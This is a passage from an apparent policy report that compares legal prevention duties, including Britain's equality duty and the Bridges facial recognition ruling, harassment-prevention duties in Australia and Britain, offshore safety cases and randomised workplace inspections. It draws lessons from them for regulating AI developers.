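| Demonstrated progress by 2017 | Share of the 610 outcomes |
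|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Limited | 26% |
| Moderate | 6% |
| Comprehensive | 0.3% |

The authorities reported some action on 584 of the outcomes, or 96%, but could show that it had helped anyone for only about a third. Detailed plans made little difference. Some authorities described in 2013 how they would measure progress and then never did so. Authorities set numerical targets for 25 outcomes, but by 2017 they had reported meeting one and missing two, and their reports on the other 22 didn't make the result clear. One authority published more than 90 pages on its progress in 2015 and one page in 2017.

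An authority that did not demonstrate progress may still have helped people without recording it. Reported improvements may also overstate an authority's effect, since some authorities admitted that other organisations had done the work behind them. The authorities did best where an outcome concerned a specific inequality, such as young people's difficulty in finding work.

The researchers also looked at the pay and staffing figures that authorities had to publish. Of 148 authorities with at least 150 employees, only 69 had published figures that allowed a comparison of their gender pay gaps in 2013 and 2017. The gap had narrowed at 47 of them and widened at 21. The average share of disabled staff rose by 0.6 percentage points, but better records could explain some of the rise, because authorities often did not know whether their employees were disabled. The study had no comparison group,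 so it cannot show how much of either change the duty caused.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

The most important test so far of how the duty applies to AI involved South Wales Police, which began trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, software compared them with a watchlist, and officers checked any match before stopping someone. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, applied for judicial review with the support of the charity Liberty. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because it had breached the equality duty.

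The force had written an equality impact assessment before the trials, but it had not considered that the software might misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than white men. Researchers had already found this problem in other facial recognition systems.

Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and nobody did. The duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out, and the court held that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free from unacceptable bias. The force argued that an officer checked every match, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too and that checking matches was no substitute for investigating the software. The force also relied on a witness statement, but the Fairness and Meritocracy Commission notes that it had obtained the statement in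 response to the lawsuit, not to comply with the duty.

A witness for the supplier said that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. Bridges's expert could not check this because the supplier would not disclose details of the data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges accepted that the refusal might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, because a public authority can't delegate its equality duty to a supplier.

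South Wales Police did not appeal. With London's Metropolitan Police, it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software's accuracy showed no statistically significant differences by race or sex at the recommended setting. At lower settings, which produce more matches, the software was more likely to misidentify Black people. The police therefore learned that they should not lower the setting.

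*Bridges* is better evidence than most of the surveys that a duty to consider a risk can lead to useful safety work. The court asked whether the software was biased, a specific question that a laboratory could answer. An ordinary discrimination claim would have been much harder to win, because Bridges would have needed evidence of bias, and nobody had tested for it.

But the tests came years after the police started using the software, and only because a campaigner backed by a charity was willing to go to court. The duty also fell on the buyer rather than the manufacturer, although only the manufacturer had the training data. Buyers can refuse software that a supplier won't let them test, but a single police force has limited power to change a global company's policy. A duty on AI developers would apply to the companies that hold the information.

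### The dispute over repeal

On 9 June 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the duty "in its entirety". She would keep the rest of the Equality Act as a "shield" against discrimination, according to The Week's *Equality guidelines* (2026). Her speech came amid a dispute about policing after the murder of an 18-year-old student, Henry Nowak. *Scrapping equality laws alone will not fix the culture it leaves behind* (Kotecha, 2026) notes that Reform UK is also committed to dropping the duty. The party's leader, Nigel Farage, objects mainly to what he sees as preferential treatment of some groups.

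The Fairness and Meritocracy Commission argues for repeal on legal grounds. It says the duty is too vague for a public body to know in advance whether it has complied, so cautious officials produce unnecessary assessments. Some also wrongly think that a duty to consider equality tells them what to decide. In 2025 the High Court found that the chief constable of Northumbria had wrongly believed that the duty required her to let officers march in a Pride parade.

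The commission also describes a "tidal wave" of litigation, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 2013 review counted 27 cases about the duty among 500 judicial reviews (about 5%). The commission's own sample of 70 cases came from a list of significant judgments, so it can't show how common such cases are.

Its claim that the duty is unnecessary is harder to reconcile with its complaint about the burden. Repeal would prevent many lawsuits only if other grounds of judicial review don't already cover the same failings, and in that case some people would lose a protection they now have. The Supreme Court said in *Hotak* that the duty would make some otherwise lawful decisions unlawful.

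Defenders of the duty tend to blame its disappointing results on weak enforcement. In 2019 a House of Commons committee concluded that individuals should rarely have to enforce equality law themselves and that the regulator should do far more. Conley adds in *A review of available information on the use of impact assessment* that section 149 reduced the involvement of affected groups in England. Groups that have no say in a decision may have to challenge it in court afterwards. In *Scrapping the Public Sector Equality Duty won't create the change Badenoch wants*, Hoddinott and Rowland doubt that repeal would change the culture of public bodies or improve services.

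The Fairness and Meritocracy Commission replies that stronger enforcement of an unclear duty would only produce more litigation. It has a point, since a body that fears a lawsuit but doesn't know what the law requires has good reason to write longer assessments. But this supports clarifying the duty as much as repealing it. *Bridges* suggests that enforcement is most useful when it makes a body answer a specific question about a foreseeable harm.

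The Labour government has shown more interest in extending equality duties than in removing them. In 2025 it called for evidence on how to ensure that everyone exercising public functions, including private contractors, meets the section 149 duty. It had also promised to bring section 1 of the same Act into force, which requires certain authorities to have due regard to reducing inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026, and in October Firth (2026), in *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something*, was still urging the party to make section 1 effective. Section 149 remains in force, and its survival probably depends on the next general election, due by 2029.

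## Duties on employers to prevent sexual harassment in Australia and Britain

Newer duties in Australia and Britain require employers to take steps to prevent sexual harassment. They are stricter than the equality duty on British public bodies, which only requires those bodies to consider prevention. The newer duties also apply to private companies, which makes them a closer parallel to a duty on AI developers.

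### Why Australia stopped relying on complaints

When the *Respect@Work* inquiry reported in 2020, fewer than one in five harassed workers made a formal report or complaint. According to the law firm Swaab's *Federal Government responds to AHRC Respect@Work report*, submissions to the inquiry described a system that confused both victims and employers.

Most of the workplace sexual harassment found in the 2022 national survey was not formally reported, so a complaint system would miss it. A third of workers had been sexually harassed at work in the previous five years, including 41% of women and 26% of men, according to Grace Papers' *Australia* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises employers on the duty. At that year's reporting rate of 18%, about six in every 100 workers had formally reported harassment, and another 27 had experienced it without formally reporting it.

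Australia has more than 14 million people in work, but few harassment cases reach the national regulator. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) counts a record 626 complaints under the Sex Discrimination Act, not all of them about harassment. Workers can also complain to state bodies.

Complaints also rarely change much beyond the individual case. In 2024–25, the Commission settled 30% of complaints across all types of discrimination through conciliation, and 19% of those settlements helped people other than the complainant, for example through new training at the workplace. About 6% of complaints therefore led to wider change in this way. The Commission's president, Hugh de Kretser, wrote in the same report that discrimination law places "too much burden on individual people complaining to change unfair systems".

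The inquiry made 55 recommendations. Parliament's 2022 reform carried out seven of them and created the prevention duty, according to Torrens's *Anti-Discrimination and Human Rights Legislation Amendment (Respect at Work) Bill 2022* (2022).

### What section 47C requires

Section 47C of the Sex Discrimination Act requires every business, including sole traders, to take reasonable and proportionate measures to prevent five kinds of conduct: sexual harassment, sex discrimination, harassment based on sex, creating a workplace that is hostile to one sex, and victimising people who complain. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on the size, nature and resources of the business, and on how practical and expensive the measure would be, so a bank has to do more than a café with four staff.

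That would leave most employers guessing, so the Commission's guidelines set out seven standards.

| Standard | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Make sure senior leaders understand the duty, act on it and set an example |
| Culture | Build a respectful workplace where people feel able to speak up |
| Knowledge | Adopt a policy on behaviour and train staff in it |
| Risk management | Look for the conditions that make harassment likely and change them |
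| Support | Help people who experience or witness harassment |
| Reporting and response | Offer several ways to report, and respond promptly and consistently |
| Monitoring, evaluation and transparency | Collect data on harassment, learn from it and be open about it |

The Commission uses the guidelines to judge whether employers comply, and courts may also consider them. According to Edelman's theory, employers and their consultants in the United States decided what a vague law meant, and judges later accepted their interpretation. In Australia, the regulator interpreted the law first. The standards also go beyond the policy and complaint procedure that satisfied many American judges, since employers have to look for risks that nobody has complained about.

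However, none of the standards sets a result that an outsider could check, such as a fall in the share of staff who report harassment in an anonymous survey. An Australian employer could therefore produce a document for each of the seven standards without making its workplace any safer. Northern Ireland's fair employment duty did include a figure that outsiders could check.

### How the Commission can enforce the duty

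The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Positive Duty under the Sex Discrimination Act 1984 (Cth)* (2025), its enforcement policy, describes the process.

1. The Commission must reasonably suspect that an employer is breaching the duty. This takes more than a possibility but less than a reasonable belief. The suspicion can come from workers, unions, other regulators, research or the media, and nobody has to make a complaint.
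2. It can then open an inquiry without the employer's consent. It has to tell the employer why, but can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Knowingly giving it false information is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison.
3. Before finding a breach, it must let the employer respond. If it does find one, it must give reasons, and it may recommend changes.
4. It can issue a compliance notice that tells the employer what to do and allows at least 21 days to do it. The employer can ask the Commission to reconsider the notice, or ask a court to change or cancel it.
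5. If the employer ignores the notice, the Commission can ask a federal court to order compliance.

The Commission can instead accept an enforceable undertaking, a binding agreement in which the employer commits to specific steps by set dates. It prefers to seek voluntary cooperation first and use these powers only if that fails.

None of these steps includes a fine for breaching the duty. Suppose a prevention programme costs $100,000 a year, and an employer ignores the duty for five years before the Commission catches it. The employer has saved $500,000, and the compliance notice only requires it to start the programme. If the programme's cost were its only concern, the employer would do best to wait for a notice, even if one were certain to come. In practice, an inquiry also brings legal bills and bad publicity, and harassment itself is expensive because people leave.

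An employer that signs an undertaking takes on more financial risk than one that receives a notice. If it breaks the undertaking, a court can order it to hand over any money it gained by doing so and to compensate anyone who suffered a loss. The policy doesn't list either remedy for ignoring a notice, although in both cases the court can make any other order it considers appropriate.

An inquiry also requires reasonable suspicion, whereas American officials could begin compliance reviews of federal contractors without evidence against the company. This threshold is workable for harassment because victims and colleagues see it happen. It would be a bigger obstacle for an AI regulator, since few people outside a developer can tell whether it skipped a safety test or ignored the result.

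### The first three years of enforcement

In 2024–25, its first full year as regulator, the Australian Human Rights Commission handled 72 reports about employers and opened four inquiries. According to its *Sex Discrimination Act’s positive duty* (2025), the four businesses are responsible for about 7,500 workers, and there was evidence that some of these workers had been exposed to serious unlawful conduct. The Commission also asked 35 other employers, with more than 125,000 workers between them, what they were doing to comply. Altogether it reached employers of just under 1% of the workforce.

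All four inquiries were still open in December 2025, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Two years of promoting positive duty compliance*. They concerned a hospitality business, a seller of financial products, a transport and logistics company, and an adult entertainment retailer. The Commission was also monitoring 14 organisations that had agreed to cooperate, and seeking information from eight large retailers with about 35,000 workers. It chose retail and hospitality because harassment is common there. In the 2022 survey, 40% of retail workers said they had experienced it in the previous five years.

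In November 2026 the Australian Human Rights Commission's public guide, *Compliance and enforcement*, listed no inquiry results, compliance notices or undertakings. The Commission normally publishes undertakings, so it has probably not accepted any. It does not commit to publishing compliance notices, so it may have issued some privately. Employers still have little public evidence of what the Commission considers a breach or what happens to a company that commits one.

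A shortage of money is part of the explanation. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, announced A$5.8 million, about 40 cents per worker, to educate employers about the duty and assess their compliance. By comparison, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that workplace sexual harassment cost Australia A$3.8 billion in 2018. The Commission's extra funding from October 2022 was for four years, according to *SCA recommendation for Australian Human Rights Commission* by GANHRI, the global body that accredits national human rights institutions. *2026-27 Budget Staffing Table* (2026), compiled by the public-sector union CPSU, shows the Commission's total staff falling from 165 to 154.

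The Commission has asked for stronger powers. In June 2025 it published *Speaking from Experience*, based on consultations with more than 300 people who had experienced harassment at work. The report called for civil penalties for breaching the duty and for limits on confidentiality agreements in harassment cases (Prpich, Bourke and Rench, 2025, *Enforcing the positive duty to eliminate sexual harassment*). The Australian Law Reform Commission separately made a similar recommendation, according to the law firm network Ius Laboris.

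Fines would remove the incentive to wait only if employers thought the Commission might investigate them. Suppose it investigates one employer in 1,000 each year, a higher rate than its record so far suggests. To deter a company that saves $100,000 a year by doing nothing, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. The Commission targets serious cases, so the worst employers are more likely than that to be investigated. Even so, Australia would need to open more inquiries and complete them, as well as introduce fines.

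Political support for the approach is uneven. Queensland planned to add a similar duty to its discrimination law, but by July 2025 it had paused the change for further consultation. Workplace safety law, which relies on inspectors and has a much longer record, still requires employers there to write a plan for preventing sexual harassment.

### Whether harassment has fallen

Nobody yet knows whether the duty has reduced harassment in Australia. The last national survey took place in 2022, before the duty could have had any effect. In its 2026 fact sheet *Gender*, the Australian Human Rights Commission was still asking the government to pay for the next one.

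Even a new survey could understate a recent fall in harassment, because the headline figure covers the previous five years. A survey in mid-2026 would have included about two and a half years before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in December 2023. If harassment had fallen by a fifth at that point, the headline figure would have dropped by only about a tenth, from 33% to roughly 30%. A question about the past 12 months would detect a change sooner.

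The best evidence of any effect comes from managers. In early 2025 the Australian Human Resources Institute surveyed 619 senior decision-makers, who rated the *Respect@Work* reforms as the most beneficial workplace change of the previous three years. About one organisation in three reported making changes directly because of them, which is a respectable result for a law with so little enforcement. It suggests that some employers respond to a clear legal duty without waiting for an inquiry, though most did not report any such change.

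Managers are also poor judges of how their workplaces treat people. In research by Grace Papers, 75% of managers thought careers progressed fairly after parental leave, but only 48% of parents agreed. The firm sells services to close such gaps, so it has an interest in finding them. Still, a similar gap is likely with harassment, because victims often don't tell their managers about it.

The Commission's own performance measures are even less informative about harassment. It reported that 96% of the 150 people who gave feedback on its online courses understood the duty better afterwards. A Senate committee reviewing agencies' annual reports said in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* that it was unclear what this increase in understanding was relative to. The Commission also counted 9,835 downloads of its resources and 13 organisations that were taking proactive steps. Only the last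 figure concerns what employers did, and it covers very few of them.

The record number of sex discrimination complaints could be good or bad news. The Australian Human Rights Commission thinks it probably reflects changes to the law in 2021 and 2022 that gave workers more protection. Since October 2024, a further change by Parliament has made people who sue for discrimination in federal court much less likely to have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose. If employers become more careful over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because they feared the regulator or the courts.

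Large lawsuits are continuing. In June 2026 women filed a class action alleging decades of systemic harassment at the mining company Fortescue (McNamara 2026, *Class action alleges 'decades of systemic sexual harassment' on female workers*). In September the Federal Court let a sex discrimination class action against the Australian Defence Force go ahead, rejecting all three of the government's objections (Romero 2026, *Federal Court greenlights sex discrimination class action against the ADF*). The allegations in both cases remain unproven, but such suits can win compensation for a whole group of workers, which a compliance notice cannot do.

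The 2022 Act requires an independent review of the reforms. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland recently appointed Kristen Hilton, a former human rights commissioner for the state of Victoria, to lead it. Without a new survey, Hilton will have to judge the duty mostly by what employers and regulators say they have done.

### Britain's duty and the 25% uplift

Britain links its duty to compensation more closely than Australia does. Since October 2024, the Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023 has required employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff.

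| | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable and proportionate measures | Reasonable steps at first, then all reasonable steps |
| Conduct covered | Sexual harassment, sex discrimination and related conduct | Sexual harassment |
| Enforcement before a claim | Australian Human Rights Commission | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Effect on a successful harassment claim | No set increase in compensation | Up to 25% more compensation |

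A British worker cannot sue just because her employer failed to take preventive steps. She first has to win a harassment claim in an employment tribunal. The tribunal then considers whether the employer breached its duty to prevent harassment and, if so, can increase her compensation by up to 25%. For a worker, the duty therefore adds to liability after harm.

The uplift adds little deterrence when few victims sue. Suppose harassment at a company does £20,000 of harm to each of 20 workers, and only one of them sues and wins that amount. The company pays for 5% of the total harm, and the full 25% uplift would raise that to 6.25%. Making it pay for all the harm would take an award 20 times as large. The uplift may matter more as a signal, because it gives lawyers and personnel managers a specific reason to ask what the company has done to prevent harassment.

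The Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the standard from "reasonable steps" to "all reasonable steps", a change the government scheduled for October 2026. The new standard matches an older rule that makes a British employer liable when one employee harasses another, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the 2023 Act, an employer could fail that test and lose the case, yet still have done enough to avoid the uplift in compensation. Under the new standard, an employer that fails the test has almost certainly breached the duty as well, and the main question left is how large the uplift should be.

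The British defence is harder to satisfy than the American one because it doesn't depend on whether the victim complained. Tribunals have also examined the quality of employers' precautions. In *Allay v Gehlen*, a 2021 racial harassment case, the employer pointed out that the harasser had attended equality training. The appeal tribunal upheld a finding that the training was stale, partly because managers who knew about the racist remarks had not reported them. An employer whose only evidence is a training record may therefore lose a case in Britain that it might have won in some American courts.

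Britain's equality regulator can act before anyone sues, and sometimes could even before the new duty took effect. In February 2023 McDonald's signed a legally binding agreement with the regulator that included training for managers and an anonymous survey of staff. Five months later the BBC reported allegations of harassment, racism and bullying from more than 100 of the company's current and recent British workers. The agreement was too new for these allegations to prove that it had failed. But they suggest that a large employer, or its regulator, can miss a lot of abuse until workers have a safe way to report it.

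According to Morning Star's *Employers urged to do more to combat harassment at work*, the regulator has urged employers to go beyond "tick-box exercises" and not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence of success, because staff may feel unable to report harassment.

### Measuring a change in culture

Supporters of these duties hope they will change workplace culture as well as procedures. Anna Cody, Australia's sex discrimination commissioner, said in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *One year strong* that the duty "isn't just about compliance". Culture here mostly means what staff expect to happen when someone is harassed. If they expect a manager to protect a successful salesman who harasses people, he has little reason to stop and his victims have little reason to complain.

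Leaders can change those expectations by punishing a valuable employee for harassment, or by promoting someone who spoke up. Anonymous reporting lets staff warn the company without exposing themselves to retaliation, and several reports about one person or branch may reveal a pattern. But the company often can't investigate an anonymous report properly or punish anyone because of it. Staff surveys can reach people who would never report harassment. They can also show where the problem is worst, if workers trust the promise of anonymity.

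Researchers usually measure this kind of culture by describing an incident and asking staff whether managers would take a complaint seriously, whether the person complaining would suffer for it, and whether the harasser would face any penalty. The US National Academies reviewed harassment in universities and concluded that an organisation's climate, measured in roughly this way, was the strongest predictor of harassment.

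That finding supports the emphasis on culture, but it doesn't prove that improving the culture would reduce harassment. The same people often answer the questions about culture and the questions about harassment, and people who have been harassed have good reason to rate their employer badly. One solution is to ask half the staff about the culture and the other half about their experiences, then compare workplaces. A stronger test would follow the same workplaces before and after a change, as Dobbin and Kalev did with manager training, but measure culture directly.

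There is much less evidence that the Australian duty has changed culture, and most of it is what senior managers say. Better research may come from two projects funded by the Australian Research Council, in which the Commission is a partner. One is a three-year study of how regulators can address the root causes of harassment, and the other is a two-year study of people starting work in retail, hospitality, nursing and the electrical trades.

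The Commission has also been developing a survey to check how medium and large retailers are meeting the seven standards. It plans to question senior leaders, who can say whether a company has a policy and a reporting system, but shop workers are better placed to say whether anyone would dare to use that system. Surveying staff at the eight retailers the Commission has approached, and at similar retailers it has not, would be a fairly cheap way to learn whether its attention makes a difference.

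## Safety plans and inspections in hazardous industries

Accidents involving oil platforms, chemical plants and military aircraft are more like the rare, severe accidents feared from AI than are harassment and discrimination, which usually hurt one person at a time. The organisations that run these platforms, plants and aircraft have had prevention duties for decades.

### The general duty in Britain's 1974 Act

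British safety law used to consist mainly of detailed rules for particular kinds of workplace, such as factories and mines. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added general duties that apply to every employer. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires them to protect anyone else their work might endanger.

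Under a 1949 ruling about a death in a coal mine, "reasonably practicable" means that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs £1.5 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm fails the economic test for efficient care, but the Act may still require it. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

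An employer can commit a crime under the Act without hurting anyone. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum, whose cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecution only had to show that the museum had exposed the public to a possible danger, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. By contrast, the American pipe fitter who sued in negligence over asbestos could not win by showing exposure alone. British inspectors can also order improvements or stop dangerous work immediately.

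Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974. In recent years they have killed fewer than 150 people a year, including the self-employed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 probably caused some of the decline, but deaths were already falling before 1974, and mining and heavy industry have since shrunk.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent this mistake, but staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited shortly before the disaster and missed the problem.

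Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a "safety case" for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations requiring this came into force in 1993.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The process has four main steps:

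1. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen, such as a gas explosion, and estimates how likely and how deadly they are.
2. It shows that its precautions reduce those risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable.
3. It shows that its management system is good enough to keep the precautions working.
4. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, assesses the case and decides whether to accept it.

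Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an offshore installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The operator has to persuade the regulator before starting work, whereas an ordinary inspector has to find a fault before acting. The operator must also revise the case as the installation changes.

### Whether safety cases prevented disasters

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk". That evidence consisted of risk estimates, not accident counts, from a limited number of safety cases that operators had submitted to win approval. HSE expected the industry to have spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995.

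Researchers from Aberdeen University also interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for installations with identical designs, but they generally supported the idea behind it. Most thought that changes in attitudes and procedures since Piper Alpha had mattered more than new equipment.

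HSE reached a similar conclusion much later. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations*, reports that most companies, safety representatives and inspectors still considered safety cases the best way to control major hazards, but some said the documents were getting longer and harder to use. This evidence is useful but weak, because everyone consulted worked within the system.

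No accident on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. This is encouraging but limited evidence that safety cases work. If a disaster on that scale would happen once every 25 years on average without safety cases, there would be about a 22% chance of going 38 years without one by luck. The best argument for safety cases is therefore that they address the kind of failure that destroyed Piper Alpha, rather than any measurement of lives saved.

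### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft.

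Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a "tick-box" exercise.

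According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, diverted resources from managing safety and gave people false confidence. That made it worse than having no safety case, because an organisation without one at least knows that nobody has checked. Cullen himself had warned that safety cases were meant to help people think about risk and not to be an end in themselves.

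The Nimrod safety case also lacked an important protection that offshore workers have, because no independent regulator had to accept it before the aircraft could fly. The ministry helped to write the safety case for its own aircraft. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after the review.

But independent regulation doesn't always prevent this failure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI, cites research on Japan's nuclear industry which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, companies and officials followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A regulator that shares the operator's assumptions may approve the same mistakes.

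### Randomised workplace inspections

Major accidents are too rare for a good experiment, but ordinary workplace injuries are common enough to study this way. The effect of most inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection.

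Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They measured injuries using insurance claims instead of the companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

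Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The team found no significant effect on jobs, wages, sales or the survival of companies.

The same researchers later studied a larger federal programme, which covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded the study and describes it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study included 13,251 workplaces that had entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace, over about four years, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance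 (p = 0.07).

That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years. In their published analysis of the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which is very good value even if employers spent several times as much on improvements.

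These trials are stronger evidence than anything available for equality duties. They also understate the value of inspections in one respect, because they do not count companies that became safer for fear of a visit. But preventing common injuries is different from preventing disasters. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, on the day executives were visiting to celebrate its seven years without a serious injury. Similarly, an AI developer could have few everyday incidents and still be at high risk of a catastrophe.

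### Laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories using toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing pollution. The states didn't tell factories which methods to use or how much to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those covered by these laws with those elsewhere.

Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production methods to create less pollution in the first place. The difference in releases was roughly 30%, but it faded about six years after a state adopted its law. The plants reported their own releases, which weakens this evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the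 reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Massachusetts did not require companies to carry out their plans, but *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had implemented at least some of their ideas. Toxic chemicals are expensive to buy and dispose of, so some of the changes saved money, and the law made companies look for such changes. This may also explain why the effect faded, since a company that has already made the cheap changes will find fewer in its next plan.

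Frontier developers have fewer opportunities of this kind. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, but delaying a release or withholding a dangerous capability usually costs money. A law that required only a plan would therefore probably achieve less for AI than such laws did for pollution.

### What financial liability achieved

The best-known evidence that liability prevents accidents at work concerns workers' compensation. American employers must insure their staff against injury, and an injured worker is paid without having to prove that the employer was careless. Insurers charge higher premiums to employers with more claims, especially large employers. The system therefore resembles strict liability with compulsory insurance.

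In research published around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared death rates at work across states and industries with different levels of workers' compensation. They focused on deaths because generous benefits can encourage workers to report more injuries, whereas deaths are hard to hide or invent. They estimated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would be between a fifth and a third higher.

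| Policy | Compared with | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspections in California | Similar workplaces without one | 9.4% fewer injuries | At least five years |
| Random federal inspections | Other workplaces in the lottery | 4–9% fewer serious injuries | Four to five years |
| Pollution planning laws | Plants in other states | Roughly 30% lower toxic releases | About six years |
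| Workers' compensation | An estimate of what would happen without it | 17–25% fewer deaths | While the system remains in force |

Workers' compensation appears to improve safety more than inspections do, but the comparison is biased against inspections. The trials measured the effect of one extra visit to a workplace that safety law already covered, whereas Moore and Viscusi estimated the effect of an entire system. Their estimate also relies on statistical controls, rather than random assignment, to account for other differences between states with more and less generous benefits that may affect safety.

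Even so, the result is good evidence that liability can prevent harm as well as compensate victims. Liability works here because workers' compensation avoids most of the problems Shavell identified. The employer knows who was hurt and usually how, the worker doesn't have to prove fault, and the insurer can pay. Injuries are also common enough for an insurer to learn which employers are dangerous.

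None of this is true of an AI catastrophe, and an insurer can't base a developer's premium on past catastrophes if there haven't been any. The nuclear industry already faces possible harms too large to insure. As Kierans and colleagues explain, American law limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, but the limit doesn't reduce the possible damage. Moore and Viscusi's result therefore supports liability mainly for frequent, traceable harms from AI.

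### When companies should write their own plans

Coglianese and Lazer explain when a regulator should let companies plan their own precautions, an approach they call management-based regulation. The two main alternatives are to require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or to limit the harm itself, such as the amount of pollution that leaves the chimney. The best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure the harm and how much companies differ.

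| | Similar companies with stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is easy to measure** | Require a technology or limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| **Harm is hard to measure** | Require a technology | Require companies to plan |

Food safety is hard to regulate by testing products or by prescribing one method for every factory. Inspectors can't see bacteria, fresh meat may reach shops before laboratory results arrive, and factories differ. In the late 1990s American regulators began requiring meat and fish companies to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records.

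Requiring companies to plan is enough only if they will find it profitable to act on what they discover. Otherwise the law has to require them to act as well, but this can discourage them from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10% chance of finding an improvement that saves it $1 million, which makes the search worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix, the search loses $100,000 on average, so the company has a financial reason not to look.

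An AI developer has the same incentive if discovering a dangerous capability would force it to delay a profitable model. A law that restricts dangerous models therefore also has to require developers to test for danger, and someone has to check that the tests are serious.

American food regulators struggled with that task. Three years after the fish rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Inspectors visited once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat plants had inspectors on site all the time, but they could only check whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When specialists reviewed 47 meat plants in depth, they found significant violations at 44, mostly because the company had not analysed its hazards fully.

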